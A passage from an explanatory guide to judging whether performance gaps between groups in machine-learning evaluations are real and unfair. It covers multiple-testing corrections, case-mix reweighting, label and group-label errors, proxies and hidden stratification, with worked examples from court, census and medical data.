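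The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k/m times the chosen rate, where m is the number of tests. The evaluator then finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and reports that gap and every gap earlier in the list. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.045 and four above 0.2. Without a correction, six are significant at the 5% level. Bonferroni leaves two, and Benjamini–Hochberg at a 5% rate leaves four.

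In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) applied this kind of limit to COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. They used data on 6,781 people to examine 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. Their method flagged groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, while keeping the expected share of false flags at 10%. Tang and colleagues also searched combinations of traits in the COMPAS data and found that the tool gave Black men under 25 high-risk ratings significantly more often than average.

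Declaring a model fair requires more caution than reporting a gap. Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" when their test finds no significant disparity, but a model could pass simply because the groups are small. Cherian and Candès instead calculate how large the gap in each group could be, with 95% confidence that all of these limits hold at once. Small groups get looser limits, so a lack of data isn't mistaken for good performance.

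A correction works only if it counts every comparison, including those the evaluator looked at and dropped. When nobody knows that number, the best remedy is to test the gap again on fresh data. In the example with ten groups whose true accuracy is 80%, the group that scored worst would average about 74% in the original test and 80% on new cases.

New judgments can provide fresh data for a court benchmark, although the law and the kinds of complaint may have changed in the meantime. An evaluator who can't wait for them can search for gaps in half of the test cases and check those gaps in the other half, keeping siblings and other related cases together. Each slice would then have half as many cases, so the margin of error on the 8-point gap would grow from about 8 points to 11.5.

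## Does a gap come from the model or from the mix of cases?

A gap that holds up on fresh data is unlikely to be chance, but it may still come from the cases and not from the model. Suppose a model has these accuracies on 1,000 cases from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% (800 cases) | 92% (300 cases) |
| Hard cases | 60% (200 cases) | 62% (700 cases) |
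| All cases | 84% | 71% |

The model's overall accuracy is 84% on Group A and 71% on Group B, even though it does better on Group B's easy and hard cases than on Group A's cases of the same difficulty. The gap arises because 70% of Group B's cases are hard, compared with 20% of Group A's. The model gets 92% of Group B's easy cases right and 62% of its hard ones. If Group B had Group A's mix, the model's accuracy on it would be 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 62 = 86%, two points above Group A.

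In Simpson's paradox, a relationship between two variables reverses or disappears once the data are grouped by a third variable. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of statistical traps for language models, includes an example in which a drug seems to help patients overall but harms them within every age group.

Pooled scores can hide a real problem too. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but splitting them by context revealed significant declines for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability when the context was ambiguous.

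### Deciding which cases are hard

Benchmarks seldom record how hard each case is, so evaluators have to estimate it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tests four models on English questions and on questions in Indian languages from a different benchmark. Average accuracy was 62% in English and 48% in Indian languages. The two sets of questions may differ in subject and difficulty, so the paper doesn't attribute the gap to language. It also compares questions of similar difficulty, which it measures for each model by how many of the other three models answer the question correctly.

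This definition can hide a weakness that all the models share. If all four read Hindi badly, Hindi questions will count as hard because they are in Hindi, and a comparison at equal difficulty won't show the problem. *Think Globally, Group Locally* (2025) instead measures difficulty from the items themselves, which are word-grouping puzzles. Scores fall considerably as the number of groups in a puzzle rises. A measure like this doesn't depend on how well models read a language, but it covers only the kinds of difficulty that someone thought to count.

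Individual questions can also favour one group. A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies the idea to families of language models. Keeping only the questions that behave most alike across families reversed just 2.5% to 4.2% of the comparisons between models from different families. Changing the subject of the questions has a much larger effect. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs change order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

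### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out which gaps to expect from the way the data arose. They use causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In some problems the inputs influence the label, as when the facts of a case influence the ruling. In others the label produces the inputs, as when a disease produces the shadows on an X-ray. Groups can differ in two simple ways in each kind of problem:

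| Name | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The outcome for given inputs | More complaints against one state concern prisons, but the court treats the same facts alike |
| Outcome shift | The outcome for given inputs | The inputs | An unrecorded factor, such as the quality of the lawyers, changes the rulings |
| Label shift | The base rate | How cases with the same label look | A disease is more common in one group but looks the same on an X-ray |
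| Presentation shift | How cases with the same label look | The base rate | A disease is equally common in both groups but has different symptoms |

Real data usually combine several of these. In Pfohl and colleagues' graphs, an unrecorded factor that is more common in one group, rather than group membership itself, affects the inputs or the outcome.

They then consider the best possible predictor, which assigns every outcome its true probability given the inputs. In all four situations, even this predictor may still perform better on one group than the other.

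Suppose the court finds a violation in 95% of complaints about slow trials and 60% of complaints about police violence, regardless of the state. A model given only the subject of a complaint can do no better than always predict a violation. Slow trials make up 80% of State A's cases and 30% of State B's, and the rest concern police violence, so the model's accuracy is 88% for State A and 70.5% for State B. Closing the gap would require either more informative facts about the police cases or a deliberately worse model for State A.

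Equal scores can mislead for the same reason. A model that is 70% accurate on both states would show no gap, but it would be 18 points less accurate on State A than it could be.

### Comparing a group with similar cases

Pfohl and colleagues propose to compare each group's score with that of the whole population, reweighted to match the group on a chosen variable V:

T_a = (score of group a) − M_a

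M_a is the average score of all cases, weighted in proportion to P(A = a | V), the probability that a case with that value of V belongs to group a.

In the opening example, V is difficulty. Group B has 300 of the 1,100 easy cases and 700 of the 900 hard ones, so the weights are 0.27 for an easy case and 0.78 for a hard case, whichever group it comes from. These weights give the population Group B's mix:

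| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group's own accuracy | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Population accuracy, unweighted | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Population accuracy, reweighted to the group's mix | 84.7% | 70.3% |
| T_a | −0.7 | +0.7 |

Group B goes from 6.5 points below the population to 0.7 points above it. T_a understates the two-point difference within each kind of case because the population includes the group itself, so a large group is compared mostly with its own cases. Weighting one group directly to match another would avoid this, but rare kinds of case can then get very large weights, which makes the result unstable.

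Counting cases by hand, as in this example, doesn't work when V consists of many variables, so Pfohl and colleagues train a second model to predict the group from V and use its probabilities as the weights.

A variable explains a gap, in their terms, if the gap disappears once the groups have the same distribution of that variable. They examine three candidates: the inputs, the true labels and the model's predicted risk. Which of them works depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model knows each case's group:

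| Difference between groups | Model without group membership | Best possible model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs | Inputs or predicted risk |
| Label shift | Labels | Predicted risk |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a combination | None of the three | Predicted risk |

Under covariate shift, cases with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome in both groups, so a model that uses only those inputs is right equally often on such cases in either group. Under label shift, cases with the same label have the same distribution of inputs in both groups, so the model's recall is also the same. Its accuracy and precision can still differ because the base rates differ, as in the earlier arithmetic.

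Predicted risk works for the best possible model that uses group membership, because that model is calibrated within each group. Under covariate shift, it also works for the best model that doesn't use group membership, since adding it would not improve the predictions. In the other situations, adding group membership does improve them.

### Tests on simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked these results on simulated data with two groups and one numerical input, using 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases in each situation. For models that weren't given group membership, controlling for the inputs removed the differences in log loss only under covariate shift, or when the input almost identified the group. Controlling for the labels generally removed them only under label shift.

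The settings of the label-shift simulation also give an idea of how large the unavoidable gaps can be. The base rate was 50% in one group and 10% in the other. With a cutoff of 50%, the best possible model that knows the group would have these scores:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 93% | 46% | 0.92 |

The model ranks cases equally well in both groups, so the gap in recall appears only when it applies the same cutoff to groups with different base rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) finds that gaps between patients of different races and sexes also arise at a shared cutoff. A hospital can change the cutoff without retraining the model, but the trade-offs between fairness criteria described earlier still apply.

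For real data, Pfohl and colleagues used two tasks from the US census bureau's survey of Californians. One was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with about 950,000 people. The other was to predict whether a person under about 65 with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance, with about 729,000 people. The base rates varied widely by race and ethnicity:

| Group | Earned over $50,000 | Had public health insurance |
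|---|---|---|
| White | 50.4% | 29.9% |
| Asian | 44.9% | 28.6% |
| Multiracial | 37.4% | 32.3% |
| Black | 32.7% | 50.7% |
| Other | 30.4% | 39.7% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 39.3% |

On the income task, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved the predictions only slightly, and controlling for the other inputs explained more of the gaps than it did on the insurance task. The income task is therefore closer to covariate shift, meaning that people with the same education, occupation and working hours had fairly similar chances of earning over $50,000, whatever their race.

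On the insurance task, race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs generally didn't explain the gaps. Something related to race that the inputs leave out must affect who has public insurance. It could be household size and income, which affect eligibility.

In the income task, the model's predicted risks were also somewhat wrong for the "Other" group, which combines Native American and Pacific Islander people. Adding race and ethnicity as an input didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted this group poorly because it had so few members.

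### What the controlled comparison can miss

Controlling for difficulty may not reveal a badly fitted model. Suppose a better model could get 85% of the hard cases right in the opening example, but the developer's model gets only about 60% because its training data contained few of them. The shortfall lowers overall accuracy by 5 points for Group A and about 16 for Group B. Controlling for difficulty would still show almost no gap, because the model is about equally bad at both groups' hard cases. Comparing it with a model trained on more hard cases would reveal the problem.

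The test is also useless if the inputs identify the group. The facts of a court case usually name the country, so a second model reading the full text could almost always identify it. That model would give State B's cases a weight close to 1 and all others a weight close to 0. The reweighted population would then consist of State B's own cases, and T_a would be zero however badly the model being tested did on them. An evaluator would have to control for selected facts, such as the type of complaint and the number of applicants, and leave out anything that identifies the state.

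Biased selection is harder to detect. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, negative cases had an 80% chance of entering the data in both groups, while positive cases had a 50% chance in one group and 25% in the other. If a case has a 50% chance of being positive, a model that fits the selected data perfectly will estimate its risk at 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. These estimates are correct for the selected data, so the model passes the predicted-risk test there, but it underestimates the risk in the full population, and by more in the second group.

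Selection that depends only on the inputs or the group does less harm. It can change average scores, but the best model that uses group membership still predicts the right probabilities. Selective labels often cause the more serious problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a decision-maker could seem to achieve equality by accepting similar people from each group, even if the groups as a whole remain unequal.

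Choosing the wrong control can even create a gap. Suppose a court's highest chamber hears only cases that are legally difficult or politically important, and that difficulty and importance are otherwise unrelated. Any unimportant case in that chamber must then be difficult. If a larger share of State B's cases are important, its cases in the chamber will be easier on average than State A's, even if the two states' cases are equally difficult overall. Because of this effect, known as Berkson's paradox, an evaluator who compares only cases from the highest chamber would conclude that the model favours State B.

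The variable that explains a gap may itself result from injustice. If discrimination keeps people out of well-paid occupations, controlling for occupation removes part of discrimination's effect from the comparison. A gap that comes from the mix of people can therefore still be harmful.

In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) report on their model for predicting which surgical patients would continue to use opioids. The model had an AUC of 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients. The researchers had expected it to perform worse for Black patients because they made up less than 5% of the data.

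Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient with the one or two most similar white patients. The AUC for the matched white patients was 0.88 or 0.89, so the gap shrank from about 0.07 to 0.04. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but matching had also removed most of the white patients, which makes any difference harder to detect. Black patients varied more in illness, social disadvantage and predicted risk, and patients are easier to rank when their risks are further apart. The researchers suspect that earlier inequalities, such as unequal access to care, helped produce these differences. If so, the higher AUC for Black patients is partly a consequence of worse treatment. Matching can't confirm this, because it doesn't show why the patients differ.

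### Dividing a drop into parts

The reweighted comparison builds on a method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, for models that do worse in a new setting than in the one they were trained for. Their method divides the drop into parts due to the mix of inputs and a part due to the relation between inputs and labels. It can only compare that relation on inputs that occur in both settings, so it defines a shared mix

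s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new settings. Inputs that are common in both get the most weight. If Group A from the opening example is the old setting and Group B the new one, the shared mix has 58% easy cases, and the drop from 84% to 71% divides like this:

| | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, own mix | 84.0% | |
| Group A, shared mix | 77.5% | −6.5 |
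| Group B, shared mix | 79.5% | +2.0 |
| Group B, own mix | 71.0% | −8.5 |

The changes in mix lower accuracy by 15 points in total, while the model's better performance on comparable cases raises it by 2. Cai and colleagues point out that the division of the mix effect into two parts is somewhat arbitrary, but it can help a developer choose a remedy. A large drop between the training mix and the shared mix suggests that the training data already contain enough of the difficult cases and only need reweighting. If most of the drop comes between the shared mix and the new setting's mix, the new setting has many cases that were rare in training, and the developer may have to collect more of them.

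Two models predicted whether people had a job. The first was trained only on people aged 25 or under and was 66% accurate on the general population. Collecting data on all ages raised this to 73%. The second model's training data included all ages but too many young people, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise its accuracy from 69% to 80%.

In a third experiment, a model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and employment. But the researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland are more educated on average. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent change in the relation was partly a difference in the mix of education levels.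 Whether a gap is attributed to the mix of cases or to a changed relation therefore depends on which variables the data include.

The method can also show why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image model trained to make old and new images indistinguishable in its representation, much as adversarial removal does for groups. The part of the performance drop due to differences in the representation shrank, but the part due to changes in how the representation relates to the labels grew, and the model did no better on new images than a standard one.

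Pfohl and colleagues applied this shared-mix method to their simulations and got largely the same results as they did with their reweighted comparison. The shared-mix method suits a comparison of two groups and ignores cases that only one of them has. The reweighted comparison keeps each group's full mix and works for any number of groups, but it gives only the difference that remains after reweighting.

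### Extensions to subgroups and language models

A model's overall performance can drop slightly while its performance on one subgroup drops sharply, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the decomposition to subgroups. Its method tests whether a change in the inputs has made performance unacceptably worse in any subgroup above a minimum size. A separate test does the same for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If either test finds a problem, the method looks for a few variables that could explain it. In experiments on real data, the method identified subgroups whose results had worsened and suggested targeted changes that reduced the decline.

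Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, adapt the decomposition to language models that stand in for survey respondents. A simulated panel can contain the wrong mix of people or give the wrong answers for people of a given kind. Suppose 40% of a company's customers are young. Half of the young customers would buy a new product, and so would 20% of the older ones, which makes 32% overall. The simulated panel is 70% young, and 65% of its young members say they would buy:

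| | Share who would buy |
|---|---|
| Real customers | 32% |
| Simulated panel | 51.5% |
| Simulated panel, reweighted to 40% young | 38% |

Reweighting removes 13.5 points of the error. The other 6 points remain because the model exaggerates young people's interest, and correcting that requires answers from real customers. A correction for the whole population can still increase the error for some subgroups. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Krsteski and colleagues in which such a correction reduced the error for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%.

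Selection by outcome also causes problems here. Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which a person's decision to respond depended on the answer they would have given. Their corrected estimates were still badly biased, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, take another approach to gaps between languages. They tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks and treated each score as

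score = average + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise

The benchmark effect keeps a language from looking weak just because it appears in harder benchmarks. The remaining language effects had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points on understanding tasks and 8.8 on reasoning tasks. Features such as a language's script, family, distance from English and amount of available data accounted for 79% of the variation in these effects on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks.

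If a model scores badly in a language because its developers had little training text in that language, the weakness is still in the model, not in the test questions. The strongest single predictor was how closely the model's internal representation of a language resembled that of English, which is also a property of the model. These are correlations, so making the representations more alike might not raise the scores.

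Researchers can also generate the data themselves, so that they know how much the groups should differ. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked four language models which of two simulated patients should have priority. Some fields in the patients' records varied with a hidden group. The researchers replaced one patient's values in those fields with values typical of the other group and measured how much each model's choices changed.

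When the fields had no bearing on a patient's risk, the models' choices should not have changed at all, but their probability of choosing the patient changed by 21 to 29 points even after they had seen 80 labelled examples. The models changed their choices by similar amounts when the fields did predict risk. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices changed by 24 points when the correct change was zero, and by 21 points when a statistical model fitted to the same examples changed by 23. The first result is an error and the second is about right, but an evaluator working with real patients couldn't tell them apart without knowing how much the fields predict.

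The same difficulty arises whenever an important variable is missing from the data. *Omitted variable bias in language models under distribution shift* (2026) considers how strong the missing variables might be and calculates limits on how badly a language model could do in the new setting, rather than estimating its performance exactly.

### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

All of these methods take the recorded labels as correct. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the cases in each of two groups, but 2% of the labels are wrong in one group and 15% in the other. If the model's errors and the label errors are unrelated, the measured accuracy on a yes-or-no task is

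measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is the true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. The second term covers cases in which the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. The measured accuracies are 88.4% and 78.0%, a gap of more than 10 points that comes entirely from the labels.

Label errors can also hide a gap. If the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the test labels, the model may learn to repeat them, and the evaluator will count its wrong answers as right.

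The reweighted comparison can't distinguish unequal label errors from outcome shift, because with either one, the same inputs lead to different recorded outcomes in the two groups. When label errors are unequal, adding group membership to the model can improve its measured score because the model learns which group's labels are more often wrong.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels without changing the model. They measured calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On an income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. The percentage change was larger for the smallest group than for the largest in every dataset, although it also depends on each group's initial calibration error.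 Flipping training labels had a similar effect, and flipping even 5% could significantly change the results for small groups.

Real label errors are seldom random. In medical images, annotators may outline organs less carefully for some groups of patients. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, look for such errors by comparing the labels with the model's confident predictions. The comparison doesn't need perfect labels, but a model trained on biased labels may be confidently wrong in the same way. Their method for reducing the resulting gaps also depends on knowing which group has the cleaner labels.

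Labels still need to be fixed even if a model is trained to treat the groups equally. *GFLC* (2025) cites an analysis by Wang and colleagues showing that such training can make the model less accurate and less fair if it doesn't account for how label errors differ between groups.

A more direct check is to have experts relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the model's predictions. For a court benchmark, lawyers could reread the judgments and check the recorded outcomes. If 2% of the recorded outcomes were wrong in one group and 15% in the other, about 100 judgments per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

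## Do the recorded attributes measure the groups that matter?

Group labels can be wrong too. Courts, journals and websites keep records for their own purposes, and the records often lack the attribute an evaluator wants to compare. Researchers then use a proxy, a recorded fact that stands in for an unrecorded one, such as the country of an author's university in place of the author's first language.

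### Proxies in judgments, papers and user profiles

In FairLex's European Court data, applicants' gender and age come from text-search rules. Chalkidis and colleagues don't report checking these rules against hand-labelled cases. Age is recorded as of the judgment, so someone who was 30 when the police mistreated them and 40 when the court ruled counts as middle-aged. Two tables in the FairLex paper show the same total of 5,694 training cases with a known gender, but one shows 1,507 women's cases and the other 1,287. This may only be a misprint, since the percentages in the first table fit the counts in the second.

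Two studies of how academic writing changed after ChatGPT depended on identifying which authors were native English speakers. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, studied 823,798 abstracts and inferred each first author's language from the country where that author had published most. In 76% of a sample of 2,000 papers, the first and last authors were from the same country, and only 12% of authors had worked at institutions in more than two countries. Neither figure shows how often the inferred language was right. A researcher who grew up in China but has published only from the United States would fit both patterns and still be misclassified as a native English speaker.

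Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, used a language model to classify 109,393 articles by whether the first author's listed affiliation was in one of six English-speaking countries. The model's classifications matched the researchers' on all 100 articles they checked by hand, and three versions of the model gave matching results on all 1,000 articles in another sample. These checks validate only the institution's country, and both papers acknowledge that this can differ from the author's language background.

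Shao and colleagues built a benchmark for predicting which Stack Exchange answers readers find helpful. They inferred users' gender by matching the display names on their profiles to lists of babies' names in England and Wales since 1996. They also sorted the display names into five clusters by similarity and treated each cluster as a group, because names can carry cultural cues.

It is unclear what users in the same name cluster have in common. Shao and colleagues tested how well users' descriptions of themselves predicted each attribute. On Stack Overflow, the best model identified the user's country 60.6% of the time, compared with 34.5% for always guessing the most common country. For name clusters, the best model was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 37.7% for always guessing the largest cluster. On the other three sites, the model predicted name clusters less accurately than that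 guess. A gap between these clusters may therefore have little to do with the users' backgrounds.

### How wrong group labels change a gap

Suppose a model is right about 80% of Group 1's cases and 70% of Group 0's. Of the cases recorded as Group 1, 90% truly belong to it, but so do 20% of those recorded as Group 0. If the recording errors are unrelated to the model's performance on cases from the same true group, the measured accuracies are:

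- recorded as Group 1: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79%
- recorded as Group 0: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 70 = 72%

The true gap of 10 points appears as 7. In general,

measured gap = (p − q) × true gap

where p and q are the shares of true Group 1 cases among those recorded as Group 1 and Group 0.

Even when labels are mostly accurate, the measured gap can be much smaller than the true one if one group is small. Suppose Group 1 has 100 cases, Group 0 has 1,900, and the labels are right for 95% of each. Then 95 cases from each group are recorded as Group 1. This makes p 50% and q close to zero, so the measured gap is about half the true one.

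Ben-Zion and colleagues found that native speakers' articles were 728 words longer than non-native speakers' in 2019 and 443 words longer in 2025, and argued that mislabelled authors make such differences look smaller than they are. This argument holds only if non-native speakers at institutions in English-speaking countries write like those elsewhere. For example, if they averaged 7,300 words, as native speakers do, and other non-native speakers averaged 6,400, the measured gap would be 900 words. If a fifth of non-native speakers worked in English-speaking countries, the true gap would be 720.

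### Errors that are related to the result

US lenders must not discriminate by race, but for most loans other than mortgages they generally may not ask applicants for it. Regulators have therefore inferred race from surnames and addresses, and such estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, use a simple example to show how this can exaggerate a gap:

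| Neighbourhood | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | all |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | none |

The lender approves 70% of Group A and 30% of Group B, a gap of 40 points. If an evaluator assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood, the measured rates become 100% and 0%. The members of Group B who got loans are exactly the ones this method counts as Group A.

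Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead, so that each person in the high-income area counts as 70% Group A and 30% Group B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points because the lender treats neighbours alike regardless of group. In their other example, the lender favours Group B within each neighbourhood, and the true gap is 10 points. Assigning people to the majority group gives 46 points, and weighting gives about 18. More data wouldn't remove this error, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) also points out.

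Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the effect on real people. They linked the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to average car-insurance premiums by postal area, age and gender. They then inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and area. The next table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters:

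| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from unrelated errors | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

If the errors had been unrelated to premiums, every gap would have shrunk. But the method tends to assign people to the main group in their area, so a Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be recorded as white. Premiums there may also be lower. This pushed the measured Black–white gap well above its true value. For the other two groups, the shrinking effect outweighed this increase.

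You can't tell from the overall accuracy of group labels how wrong the measured gap will be. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021), Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues trained seven classifiers to guess people's gender in a dataset used for predicting income. All were 83% to 84% accurate. The income model's recall for high earners differed by 11.5 points between men and women, but when measured with the guessed genders, the gap ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that a model can treat inferred groups equally and the true groups unequally.

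### Cases with no recorded group

An attribute may be missing because a person withheld the information, nobody asked for it or the law forbade asking. In FairLex, many European Court cases have no gender or age because the text doesn't give it or because there were several applicants. The scores by gender therefore mainly describe cases with one applicant. Leaving out joint cases may also affect some states more than others, since in the compensation benchmark they are more common against Russia than against Hungary.

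Leaving out cases with no recorded group can hide a gap. Suppose a model has these accuracies:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Gender recorded | 80% (800 cases) | 80% (500 cases) |
| Gender missing | 60% (200 cases) | 60% (500 cases) |
| All cases | 76% | 70% |

The evaluator can see only the first row, which shows no gap. The true gap is 6 points, because women's cases more often lack a record and the model does worse on those cases. If the model had done better on them, leaving them out would have hidden a gap in women's favor.

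The evaluator can still score the 700 unrecorded cases together. The model gets 420 right and 280 wrong, which suggests that the recorded cases aren't typical. These numbers also limit how large the gap could be. If all 420 correct predictions were for men and all 280 errors for women, men's accuracy would be 36 points higher. In the reverse case, women's would be 30 points higher. This range is too wide to be of much use, but it shows that the zero gap in the first row is weak evidence that the model is equally accurate for both.

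Missing records also leave fewer entries to compare. On Super User, a Stack Exchange site about computers, Shao and colleagues had 5,492 test entries for comparing users by reputation but only 376 for comparing them by gender. Many names presumably couldn't be clearly matched to a gender, and the researchers also kept equal numbers of men and women. The gender gap on Super User was 11.6 points, the largest on any of the four sites, but its margin of error was about 14 points.

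### Categories that are too broad

Even when an attribute is recorded correctly, its groups can be too broad for a single score to describe their members. FairLex merges 47 European states into two groups so that each has enough cases. Russia and Hungary are both in the Central and Eastern European group, but the best compensation model's average error was almost five times as high for Russia as for Hungary.

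For the US Supreme Court, Chalkidis and colleagues sorted 311 types of respondent into five categories, including "person", "organization" and "other". They report no score for "other", and the remaining four categories cover only about three-quarters of the training cases.

A category can contain unrecognised groups, a problem medical researchers call hidden stratification. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives the example of a model that separates benign from abnormal lesions but consistently calls one rare, critical type benign. Suppose 50 of 1,000 abnormal lesions are of this type, and the model finds 5 of them and 912 of the other 950. Its overall recall is still a good 91.7%, and its 10% recall on the rare type is visible only if someone scores that type separately.

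*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The affected subsets tended to be rare, poorly labelled or hard to distinguish, or to contain misleading clues that happened to occur with the diagnosis. The paper describes finding such subsets by adding more detailed labels, examining the model's errors for patterns or using an algorithm to group similar images.

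Recording more metadata helps only if someone knows which facts to record. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises marking relevant subsets in the test data, for example by patient characteristics or scanner, and making each large enough to give meaningful results. But it warns that identifying the subsets at risk is a major challenge. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically important failures don't always match the metadata developers have. Some come from quirks of a particular hospital's images or from how the hospital treats patients.

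### Checking the groups

The most direct check is to find out the true group for a random sample of test cases. The check has to measure the attribute itself, so a study of language background would need to ask authors what their first language is instead of rereading their affiliations.

Researchers can also use the sample to correct the gap. In the earlier example, dividing the measured gap of 7 points by p − q = 0.7 gives the true gap of 10 points. With 100 checked cases from each recorded group, the margin of error on p − q would be about 0.1, so the corrected gap would be between about 9 and 12 points. Uncertainty in the measured gap would widen that range.

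This correction assumes that the recording errors are unrelated to performance. To test that, the evaluator can compare the model's accuracy on correctly and wrongly recorded cases from the same true group. But a sample of 200 would contain only about 30 wrongly recorded cases, so the comparison could detect only a large difference.

The checked cases must also include the model's predictions and the correct answers. Awasthi and colleagues prove that without such cases, the same data can be consistent with either no gap or the largest possible gap. They also propose a way to choose cases so that fewer need checking. Where an organisation can't collect people's race or gender itself, Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold this information and carry out the comparison.

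Evaluators should also repeat the comparison with other reasonable groupings, chosen in advance. For the European Court, they could compare narrower regions, or individual states with enough cases. In mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that the estimated gap varied strongly with the level of certainty required to assign someone to a group. Agreement between groupings is less convincing if they share a flaw. Both studies of academic writing found that native and non-native speakers' texts had become more alike, but both inferred a writer's language from the country of the writer's institution.

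Cases with no recorded group should appear as a separate slice, with their number and score. Dividing them by the reason the record is missing also helps. In FairLex, a married couple's joint application and an individual's application with no gendered words both count as "unknown", although a model may perform very differently on them.

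## When does a gap support a claim of unfairness?

A model may still score lower on one group of cases after an evaluator has ruled out chance, wrong labels and badly recorded groups. The gap supports a claim that the model is unfair to the people in that group only if four more conditions hold. The group has to represent people the model affects, and the metric has to reflect a harm to them. The test data have to resemble the cases in which people will use the model. And the model has to fall short of a standard it ought to meet.

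Suppose a legal-aid charity uses a model to predict European Court rulings and represents only applicants for whom the model predicts a violation. As in FairLex, the model performs better on cases against Central and Eastern European states (here "eastern states") than on cases against other states.

### From a lower score to a harm

The respondent state is the applicant's opponent, and people of any nationality can complain about it. A low score on cases against France is therefore weak evidence about how well the model serves French people. The people affected are those with complaints against the lower-scoring states. Some slices correspond even less directly to a group of people. Chalkidis and colleagues count legal topics among their fairness attributes, but the gap between Swiss penal and public law raises a question of fairness only through its effect on the people who tend to bring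 those cases.

For the charity's applicants, the worst error is a prediction that a good complaint will fail, because it costs them their lawyer. Suppose the charity can choose between two models that do equally well on eastern states but differ on the others:

| | Eastern states, both models | Other states, Model 1 | Other states, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good complaints accepted | 720 of 800 | 270 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
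| Hopeless complaints turned away | 120 of 200 | 420 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% | 81% |
| Good complaints turned away | 10% | 10% | 40% |

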